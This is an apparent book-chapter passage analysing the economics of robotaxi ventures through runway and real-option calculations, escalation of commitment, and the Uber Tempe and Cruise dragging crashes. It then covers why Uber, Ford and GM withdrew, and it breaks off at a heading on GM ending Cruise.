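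Average performance can also mislead people about how much time the remaining work will take. Imagine a company that cuts its failures from one per 100 miles to one per 1,000 in two years. It has removed 90% of them, so a manager who assumes progress will continue in a straight line will expect to remove the rest in under three months. On Karpathy's rule, each further tenfold cut will take another two years, so reaching one per million will take six. When GM's president made the 2019 launch conditional on keeping up the company's "current rate of change", investors could not tell which kind of rate he meant.

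A planner does better to count how many more times the failure rate must fall tenfold, but even the current rate becomes harder to measure as the car improves. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. A hundred cars driving nonstop would record that many in less than two days if they failed once per 1,000 miles, but would need more than four years if they failed once per million miles.

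## How an expected launch date becomes a budget

Managers can set a yearly budget by dividing the money they have by the number of years until the expected launch. If they have $6 billion and expect to launch in four years, they can spend $1.5 billion a year, and they will hire engineers and build test cars to match. If the technology takes six years, the money runs out two years before the launch.

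### Runway and the chance of lasting

Call the venture's capital K and its burn rate b, meaning the money it spends each year beyond its income. Its runway, the number of years the money lasts, is K/b. If F(t) is the probability that the technology works by year t, the venture's chance of lasting long enough is

P = F(K/b)

Take an invented venture with $6 billion. (GM's spending on Cruise was on a similar scale.) Suppose the arrival time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Like the AI forecast described earlier, this distribution is skewed toward long delays. Let the median be 6 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.6, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 3.3 and 10.9 years. Then

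F(t) = Φ(ln(t/6) / 0.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

- At $1.5 billion a year, the runway is 4 years. ln(4/6) is −0.405, dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, and Φ(−0.68) is 25%.
- At $0.75 billion a year, the runway is 8 years. ln(8/6) is 0.288, dividing by 0.6 gives 0.48, and Φ(0.48) is 68%.
- Spending half as much will probably slow the work. If it moves the median to 7.5 years, the sum becomes ln(8/7.5) / 0.6, or 0.11, and the chance is 54%.

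A company that plans to run out of money at its median launch date has only an even chance of lasting until launch, however good its forecast is. For a 90% chance, this venture would need enough money for 13 years. It would have to spend about $460 million a year, assuming the lower budget does not slow the work.

With the spread held at 0.6, the chance of lasting until launch depends only on the ratio of the runway to the median wait. Halving the spending doubles the runway, so it lowers that chance only if it also more than doubles the median wait, here to beyond 12 years. That is unlikely for a large team, because part of any such project is serial time, the calendar time it needs however many people work on it. It is more plausible for a small team, because a venture may almost stop making progress if it can no longer afford a test fleet or if its best engineers leave when the budget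 falls.

The model also assumes that the venture already holds all of K. A venture inside a carmaker depends on its parent company for money, and the parent can stop paying. Suppose the parent has a 10% chance each year of withdrawing for unrelated reasons. The fast plan's chance then falls from 25% to 18%, and the slow plan's from 54% to 32%. The slow plan's chance falls more because the plan takes longer, but it is still higher than the fast plan's.

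### Racing for first place

Executives could reply that they want to win the market, and that surviving is worth little if a rival has already taken it. The ride-hailing company with the most cars may well have an advantage, since its customers wait less.

Suppose that when the plans succeed, the fast one always comes first and the slow one always comes second, and that second place is worth a fraction s of first place. The fast plan is then the better bet if 0.25 is greater than 0.54 × s, which means second place is worth less than 46% of first. If the slow plan comes first in one in four of the cases where it succeeds, the threshold falls to 28%. Second place appears to be worth that little in some markets, so a short runway can be a reasonable choice.

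In this example, though, the extra spending buys only a small lead. Moving the median from 6 years to 7.5 lengthens every possible arrival time by a quarter, so whenever the fast plan succeeds, which it does within four years, the slow plan would have succeeded within five. The fast plan therefore gains at most a year, in 25% of cases, and gives up the 29% of cases in which only the slow plan lasts long enough. The argument for racing holds only if a lead of a few months decides who gets the market. Robotaxi companies were still opening services in December 2026, six years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, so being first did not shut the others out, though nobody knows yet how much entering later is worth.

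Fast spending can also bring in new money, because investors like visible progress. But that works only while the company seems to be on schedule.

### After the date passes

In three cases out of four, the venture that spends $1.5 billion a year reaches the end of its fourth year with no money and no working product. The median launch date for those cases is the point at which F has risen by half of the remaining 75%. F then equals 62.5% (25% + 37.5%), which it reaches at year 7.3. The median remaining wait is therefore about 3.3 years, only 2.7 years less than it was four years earlier.

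| Years without arrival | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 years |
| 2 | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 3.0 years |
| 8 | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 3.0 years |

From year 6 to year 10, a forecaster who updates correctly will keep estimating that launch is about three years away. Each year of delay rules out some early dates and also makes long delays more likely. So Musk was not necessarily reasoning badly when his expected wait barely shrank between 2013 and 2019, though this does not excuse his first estimate.

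The venture would now have to spend another $4.9 billion (3.3 years at $1.5 billion a year) for an even chance of launching. On paper, a second $6 billion, spent at the same rate, would be a better investment than the first, because it would buy a 58% chance rather than 25%. Investors may still be less willing to pay than they were at the start.

One reason is that the lognormal curve assumes the technology will work eventually, and nobody can be sure of that for a particular team's approach. Suppose investors begin with a 70% belief that the approach can work at all. How far four years without success should lower that belief depends on what they expected:

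- If they had accepted the wide distribution above, a workable approach had a 75% chance of taking longer than four years. Their belief falls to (0.70 × 0.75) / (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30), or 64%.
- If the company had persuaded them that a workable approach was 90% likely to deliver within four years, their belief falls to (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30), or 19%.

Confidently announcing a launch date may help a company raise its first round of funding, but it makes an ordinary delay look like proof of failure just when the company needs a second round.

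Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, describe another reason, which applies even when both sides agree on the odds of success. In their model, an entrepreneur controls an investor's money and could divert it for private use. Success ends the flow of money, so the entrepreneur needs a large enough share of the prize to prefer finishing the project. As the odds get worse, that share takes up more of the expected return, until too little remains for the investor. The investor then slows the funding to a trickle and stops it earlier than would be efficient.

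Those results assume that the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. An investor who cannot see this also stops funding too early, although the funding may speed up before then. These results are theoretical, and few managers of driverless-car projects were stealing. But a manager who keeps a comfortable project going has a milder form of the same conflict of interest. Bergemann and Hege also expect the problem in companies' internal research budgets and in research foundations.

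A venture therefore has a better chance of lasting if it slows down before the money runs out. If the invented venture has no product after two years, it has $3 billion left and a 22% chance of lasting at its current rate of spending. Halving its spending at that point raises the chance to 39%, assuming the work slows as before.

### Paying in stages

A parent company can commit the $6 billion in stages, looking at the results of each before deciding whether to fund the next. Economists call this a real option, in which the investor pays a little now for the right to invest more later. *Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) compares such an opportunity to a call option on the stock market, because the company has the right to go ahead but no obligation.

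In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, Dixit and Pindyck (1995) advised managers to look beyond net present value, the usual calculation of a project's expected income minus its costs, with later amounts discounted. Research spending may look poor by that measure and still be worthwhile, because it can create opportunities that the company is free to take or leave.

Suppose a project costs $6 billion and has a one in three chance of producing something worth $15 billion. Ignoring discounting, a company that must commit everything at once would spend $6 billion for an expected return of $5 billion, so it should refuse. But if the first $1 billion pays for a stage that shows for certain whether the technology works, the company can spend the other $5 billion only if it does. The expected gain is then −1 + ⅓ × (15 − 5), or about $2.3 billion. That is $3.3 billion better than committing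 everything at once, because being able to stop saves the company $5 billion in two cases out of three. *Real Options*, a text on investment in telecommunications, gives the general rule that a project's full value is its ordinary net present value plus the value of the options that managers can use along the way.

The option is worth $3.3 billion only if the first stage clearly shows whether the technology works. Suppose the company instead judges the technology by one perfect ten-mile ride. A good car always passes, but so do nine in ten of the cars that fail once every 100 miles on average. The company then avoids the $5 billion in only one case out of 15, so the option is worth just $0.3 billion and the project is again a bad investment. Paying in stages helped the backers of driverless cars only if their milestones could distinguish a nearly ready car from one that was a decade away.

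Options also affect how much to invest at the start. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that being able to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while being able to get out raises it. A carmaker that could buy into the technology later therefore had a reason to start small, while a company that could hand its self-driving unit to another, as Uber did, could justify starting bigger.

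Shutting down a venture also costs money. Dixit and Pindyck treat closing a loss-making operation as an investment, because the company must first pay for things like severance. It may also have to rebuild the team from nothing if the technology arrives two years later. It may therefore be sensible for a parent company to fund a reduced team through a bad year to keep the option of continuing.

### Throwing good money after bad

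An option is worth its price only if the holder is willing to let it lapse. Psychologists have long suspected that people who started a project struggle to do this. They use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action.

In the best-known experiment, Barry Staw's from 1976, business students played a finance executive at a struggling company and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. Half then saw results for the next five years in which their division did badly while the other recovered, and half saw the reverse. Finally, they all divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. A separate group made only this second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

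In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report that students who had chosen the first division to fund gave it 64.8% of the new money ($13.0 million) after bad results and 46.0% ($9.2 million) after good ones. The effect was weaker among students who had inherited the first decision.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Armstrong and colleagues moved the case to advertising and product design and found little escalation in seven comparisons. In the first, students reinvested 57.8% after bad results and 58.8% after good ones. Michał Białek and colleagues (Economics and Business Review, 2021) used Staw's original case with 365 people. Responsibility for the first choice made no difference, and people gave more to the division that was doing well. Other results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a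 failing course of action*, found that people did react differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but it is not reliable enough to explain why a particular company kept paying.

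Staw's experiment also could not show that anyone had made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to tell which division would earn more, so they could rationally defend either choice.

A sunk cost is money that the spender cannot get back, and the sunk-cost error is to let it influence the decision to go on. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested for this error with a questionnaire. Students imagined running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the work was 90% done, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have paid for the last 10%. Other students were asked whether they would spend their last $1 million on the same plane, facing the same competition but with nothing yet invested, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

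Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups for the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already spent money on it gave an average of 41%, and the others gave 34%. The gap is modest and the money was imaginary, but the result suggests a company should be wary of launch forecasts from the people who have spent the most on the project, even if they are sincere.

Escalation and a well-run option can look the same from the outside, since in both cases a company pays again after bad news. The invented venture's chance of success has risen from 25% at the start to 58%. If the approach is sound and the prize is as large as before, its backers should pay the second $6 billion it asks for, even though doing so after four years without a product looks like escalation. They should ignore the $6 billion already spent and treat the four years as evidence.

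One common remedy is to have someone other than the original decision-maker decide on renewal. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. However, the newcomer can abandon a successful course too early, which *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) lists as a common and costly mistake in such decisions. A new chief executive who gets no credit for a predecessor's project has little reason to wait another three years for it.

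## How two crashes halted Uber and Cruise

A serious crash can take a venture's whole fleet off the road at once while it is still paying its engineers, whereas a venture that falls behind schedule usually has months or years to adjust its spending. Uber stopped testing on 19 March 2018, the day after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in October 2023, about three weeks after one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

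One crash can halt a whole fleet because every car in it runs much the same software. If one car makes a fatal mistake, the company and its regulators have to ask whether all the others would do the same. Human drivers aren't taken off the road because of someone else's fatal mistake.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with one safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

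| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
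| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |

The Uber car's sensors detected the woman from 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. As she crossed the road, it therefore treated her as a series of new objects and predicted that each would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers for that.

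Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, and by then it was too late to prevent the crash.

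By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the much-discussed delay made only a small difference. Uber also limited how abruptly the car could brake. Within that limit, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The software lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds before it recognized the emergency.

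The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With the standard braking on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

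The remaining protection was the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also named Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture".

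### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. In September and October it gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made note-taking easier. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. In November it stopped carrying passengers so it could concentrate on development.

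These decisions suggest that Uber wanted faster progress from the staff it had, but they do not prove that a particular deadline caused them. Their effect on safety is clearer. The second person might have noticed the woman or the phone. The remaining driver had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Research cited by the NTSB found that people miss more of an automated system's faults as the system becomes more reliable. A safety driver therefore becomes less dependable as the car improves, which is also when paying a second person to ride along looks least necessary. Uber's cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times, and the safety driver had completed it 73 times with the system driving.

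Uber could have used the driver-facing camera in each car to check on its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

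Uber's crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. In the 18 months before it, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit Uber's car.

### Nine months off the road

Uber suspended road tests at all its sites the next day. Arizona's governor withdrew the company's permission to test a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018, in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The software now kept a record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

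In a simulation of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The engineers had apparently fixed the technical faults within about six months. Returning to the earlier scale of testing took much longer. In November 2019, 20 months after the crash, Uber still limited its tests to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, and it expected to need four to five years to complete its new safety management system.

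A stop like this uses up runway. If the invented venture with $6 billion and a four-year runway had to stop for nine months without cutting its spending, and made no progress in that time, its chance of launching before the money ran out would fall from 25% to 15%. Uber's engineers could keep working in simulation and on closed tracks, so a real stop may reduce the chance by less.

### Cruise's expansion

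Cruise had already removed its safety drivers. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It also planned to expand. According to a report that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024), Cruise had permits for Phoenix, was pursuing a service in Austin, and had explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

Two state agencies controlled Cruise's growth in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) granted the company's request to expand. A week after the August approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The DMV then told Cruise to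 halve its fleet.

City officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon, sees these incidents as ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early (*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). He infers from the pattern of events that it did so for business and publicity reasons. Cruise was still trying to grow when the crash happened. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices the next morning to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco.

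### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove off.

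Cruise at first presented the crash as one that its car could not have prevented. Koopman combined the timelines in Quinn Emanuel's report and an attached engineering study, and they give a less favourable picture:

- While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time.
- It tracked both her and the Nissan but did not consider that they might collide.
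- She entered its lane again 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided her completely, but the car braked only just before it hit her, at 18.6 mph.

The car ran over her and stopped, then moved off a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until the software detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

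Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suggests that public criticism of cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, an attempt to reduce traffic blockages made the outcome of a rare crash far worse.

### What Cruise told people

Some remote staff saw the car pull over with the woman caught by it, but this did not reach managers. According to Quinn Emanuel, a director posted at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew by the morning, when Cruise began briefing officials.

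| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | A video that stopped at the impact, and a written report that omitted the dragging | Later that day |
| DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, while the DMV recalled one that ended at the car's first stop | 13 October |
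| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times; staff confirmed the second movement when asked | Watched it on 3 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered to play the video | 19 October |
| Journalists | A video that ended around the moment of impact | Never |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video and wait for questions. In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody described the dragging. The staff understood that the dragging mattered. Notes from their meeting to prepare for NHTSA describe it as the "biggest issue candidly".

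The executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the whole crash and did not mention the Nissan. They decided that morning not to correct their own public account. The press team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, although senior members of the team knew it had moved again.

Cruise also kept its cars running. Its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer thought that Cruise's overall record did not justify grounding it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but one event over that distance is compatible with a true rate between about one per million miles and one per 200 million. The engineers also knew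 of a specific fault that other cars might share, which was a more direct reason to stop.

### The suspension and the penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Within three days Cruise paused driverless operations in every city, and on 2 November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

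The official penalties were small by comparison:

- The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should escape sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 and eventually agreed to the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.
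- Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise paid $1.5 million. It also added missing details to four earlier crash reports.
- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors will not pursue the charge if it meets their conditions. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced this in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

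These fines total about $2.1 million. GM spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise over about eight years, an average of more than $3 million a day. Cruise also paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

It is harder to tell whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Yet it also recorded second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm was working for both Cruise and GM. It also did not interview the regulators. Ten months after the firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility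 for a criminal charge that includes an intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. That admission should count for more than the firm's finding, although companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial.

### Would candour have saved Cruise's permits?

Uber failed mainly in how it tested its cars. It put an unfinished system on public roads, switched off a working safety feature and relied on one poorly supervised person to catch the system's mistakes. Cruise's car had serious faults too, but Koopman says the failure to disclose the dragging was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. Quinn Emanuel likewise called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

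There are good reasons to believe this. Human drivers cause far worse injuries every day, the Nissan hit the woman first, and Cruise had a software fix by early November. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning and grounded its own cars, it could have asked the DMV to let them return once the fix was ready.

The car's behaviour, however, was one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension, so the DMV might have suspended Cruise even if it had been fully candid. Quinn Emanuel's view is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its clients had asked it to investigate the disclosures and it left the safety of the cars to others. Candour would probably have shortened the halt and kept more of the managers in their jobs, but it is less certain that it would have prevented a halt.

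### Stopping part of a service

Waymo has corrected faults in its cars without closing its whole service. In February 2024, it recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix. In May 2025, it recalled the software in 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In both cases, it had already installed a fix before the recall. When it paused freeway rides in 2026, it kept carrying passengers on other streets.

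A company can recall its driverless cars with just a software update, or take them off one type of road. Managers who have prepared these smaller steps don't have to choose between carrying on as before and stopping everything. Vogt faced roughly that choice when his engineers proposed grounding the fleet.

The comparison makes Waymo look somewhat better than it should. The collisions behind those two recalls were much less serious than Uber's fatal crash or Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian, and there was no cover-up for regulators to punish. A fault in handling freeways is also easier to isolate than a failure to detect a person under the car, because that failure could happen on any street.

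### The gap between crash and closure

Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora 33 months after the Tempe crash, and GM ended Cruise's robotaxi funding 14 months after the San Francisco crash, so attributing the end of both ventures to the crashes alone is too simple.

Both parent companies paid for a recovery before withdrawing. Uber commissioned an outside review, hired safety managers and resumed testing. Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas in the autumn of 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. If the crashes alone had caused the withdrawals, the parents would more likely have left in the first few months, when the publicity was worst and nobody knew when the cars would return. Ford, Volkswagen and Apple also withdrew from driverless-car projects, without a comparable crash.

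The crashes could still have contributed. They used up money and time, and gave executives who already had doubts a reason to reconsider the whole investment. The public record of the San Francisco crash offers little evidence of how much this mattered to GM. Smith notes that Quinn Emanuel's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's.

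## Why Uber, Ford and GM stopped paying, and what they kept

Uber, Ford and GM all stopped developing robotaxis because of cost and delay, but in different circumstances. Uber's self-driving unit had enough money for about another year. Ford thought driverless cars were unlikely to make a profit for a long time. GM owned a company that had already carried passengers without a driver, and GM stopped while a rival was expanding.

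### Uber pays to leave

Drivers receive most of what Uber's passengers pay, so a competitor with driverless cars could eventually have undercut Uber everywhere. Under Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until 2017, Uber tried to develop the technology itself. In 2016 it bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up (Begeek, *Uber veut devenir l’infrastructure de la mobilité du futur*, 2026). Waymo then brought a damaging lawsuit against Uber.

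By 2019 Uber was sharing the cost of its self-driving unit. Toyota and the parts maker Denso together invested $667 million, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), the law firm that represented Toyota.

The unit was spending roughly $500 million a year, so the new $1 billion was enough for about two years. In the autumn of 2020, people familiar with its finances told Bloomberg that the money would run out by the end of 2021. Chapman and Hull report that SoftBank, Benchmark and other Uber investors had spent months privately urging Dara Khosrowshahi, Kalanick's successor, to rethink the project. SoftBank had put money into the unit less than two years earlier. The pandemic had also cut demand for rides, and Uber was dropping expensive projects to try to make a profit in 2021.

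Uber handed the unit to Aurora, along with $400 million in cash, rather than keep paying for it alone, look for new investors or close it. In return, Uber expected to own about 26% of Aurora, or about 40% when combined with the shares of the unit's other investors and the staff who moved, according to its *Form 8-K* (2020). Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board, and the two companies agreed to work together to put Aurora's cars on Uber's network. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2021) reports that the sale closed on 19 January 2021.

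The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, which made Uber's stake worth $2.6 billion on paper. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cites a Reuters figure of $4 billion for the unit, 45% less than its 2019 valuation. The $4 billion equals 40% of Aurora's valuation. If Reuters calculated it that way, it includes Uber's $400 million investment, and the unit alone sold for closer to $3.6 billion.

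Uber paid cash equal to about ten months of the unit's spending. In return, it got rid of the yearly cost and kept a large share in a company still trying to build self-driving cars.

### What became of Uber's stake

Uber's share of Aurora has since shrunk. 13foresight, a site that tracks investors' share filings, shows Uber holding 325,973,411 Aurora shares from the end of 2024 to March 2026. Aurora's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives a total of about 2 billion shares in July. If Uber still had all its shares then, it owned about 16% of the company.

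The stake's value varies widely with Aurora's share price. It was $2.19 billion at the end of March 2025 and $1.34 billion a year later, about half its paper value in 2020. On 8 May 2026, less than six weeks later, the same shares were worth $2.3 billion.

Uber has also raised cash without selling its Aurora shares. In May 2025, it announced an offering of notes, a form of debt, that investors can exchange for Aurora shares or their value in cash (Uber, 2025). The final amount was $1.15 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Uber Technologies $1.15 billion exchangeable notes offering*. The notes pay no regular interest because investors hope to profit if Aurora's share price rises. Uber raised almost three times the cash it had put into Aurora, but it has to settle the debt by 2028 and gives up part of any large gain on the shares.

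### Uber looks for other people's robotaxis

The stake in Aurora did not meet Uber's original need for robotaxis, because Aurora put trucks first. Uber had to look for other suppliers, and the leading one was Waymo.

That relationship is now weakening. In June 2026, Waymo's cars disappeared from Uber's app in Phoenix after three years (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*). People in Austin and Atlanta could book a Waymo only through Uber, but in July Waymo gave notice that it would launch its own app there in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4% on the news (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). A company with its own driverless cars can reach passengers without Uber, which was a good reason for Uber to want its own technology. But the change leaves Uber free to offer other companies' robotaxis in both cities.

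By August 2026, Uber had more than 30 partners to choose from in robotaxis, automated delivery and driverless trucks, Begeek reports. It also planned to spend $10 billion to put 120,000 robotaxis into 15 cities, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). That is about 33 times as many cars as Waymo had in September. Like Waymo's 62,000 minivans, the plan is better evidence of ambition than of how many cars will be on the road.

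The same $10 billion would have funded Uber's old unit for 20 years at its 2020 rate of spending. The comparison is imperfect because the new money is for putting robotaxis into service, while the old money went to research with no certain result. Uber can also afford far more now. Its operating income was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

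Uber has still had delays while buying from partners. In November 2026 it began testing cars from Nuro and the carmaker Lucid without a safety driver in four towns south of San Francisco. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) reports that the public launch has moved from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027.

### Ford and Volkswagen close Argo

Ford pledged $1 billion to Argo in 2017, and Volkswagen later joined in a deal worth $2.6 billion. By 2022 Argo's cars were carrying Lyft passengers in Austin and Miami and delivering groceries for Walmart.

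In July 2022, Argo closed its operation in Washington, DC, and laid off 150 employees, calling the moves "prudent adjustments". It then failed to attract new investors, and both parent companies withdrew in October.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained the decision on a call with investors. As quoted by Wessling (2022), in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown*, Farley still believed in Level 4, but said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". The industry had put in more than $100 billion by then, and nobody had found a way to make a profit at scale. Farley thought progress still depended on several breakthroughs:

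- sensors that were both reliable and cheap
- software that could run on limited computing power without restricting how long and where an electric car could drive
- neural networks that could learn to drive more safely than people, even in very complex cities

Ford moved its money to Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which it could sell in its ordinary cars. Farley said Ford would not necessarily have to create Level 4 technology itself. In effect, Ford was betting that buying the technology later would cost less than continuing to develop it.

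Ford's $2.7 billion write-down was an accounting entry recognizing that its stake in Argo had lost its value, not a new payment. It was larger than Ford's original $1 billion pledge partly because Ford had raised the stake's value in its accounts when Volkswagen bought into Argo, so some of the loss cancelled an earlier gain on paper.

Volkswagen left the same company for a different reason. Its chief executive, Oliver Blume, said that "focus and speed count" in developing new technology. Volkswagen kept funding work on systems up to Level 4 at its software company, Cariad, and expected customers in Hamburg to be able to book its self-driving ID. Buzz van in 2025. Ford and Volkswagen had access to the same engineers and test results, but Ford stopped paying for Level 4 while Volkswagen set another launch date three years away.

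Argo had around 2,000 employees, and Farley planned to hire "several hundred" of them. In 2023 Ford set up a driver-assistance subsidiary, Latitude AI, staffed largely by former Argo engineers. Argo's founders, Salesky and Rander, started a driverless-truck company, Stack AV, the same year.

### GM ends Cruise's robotaxi work

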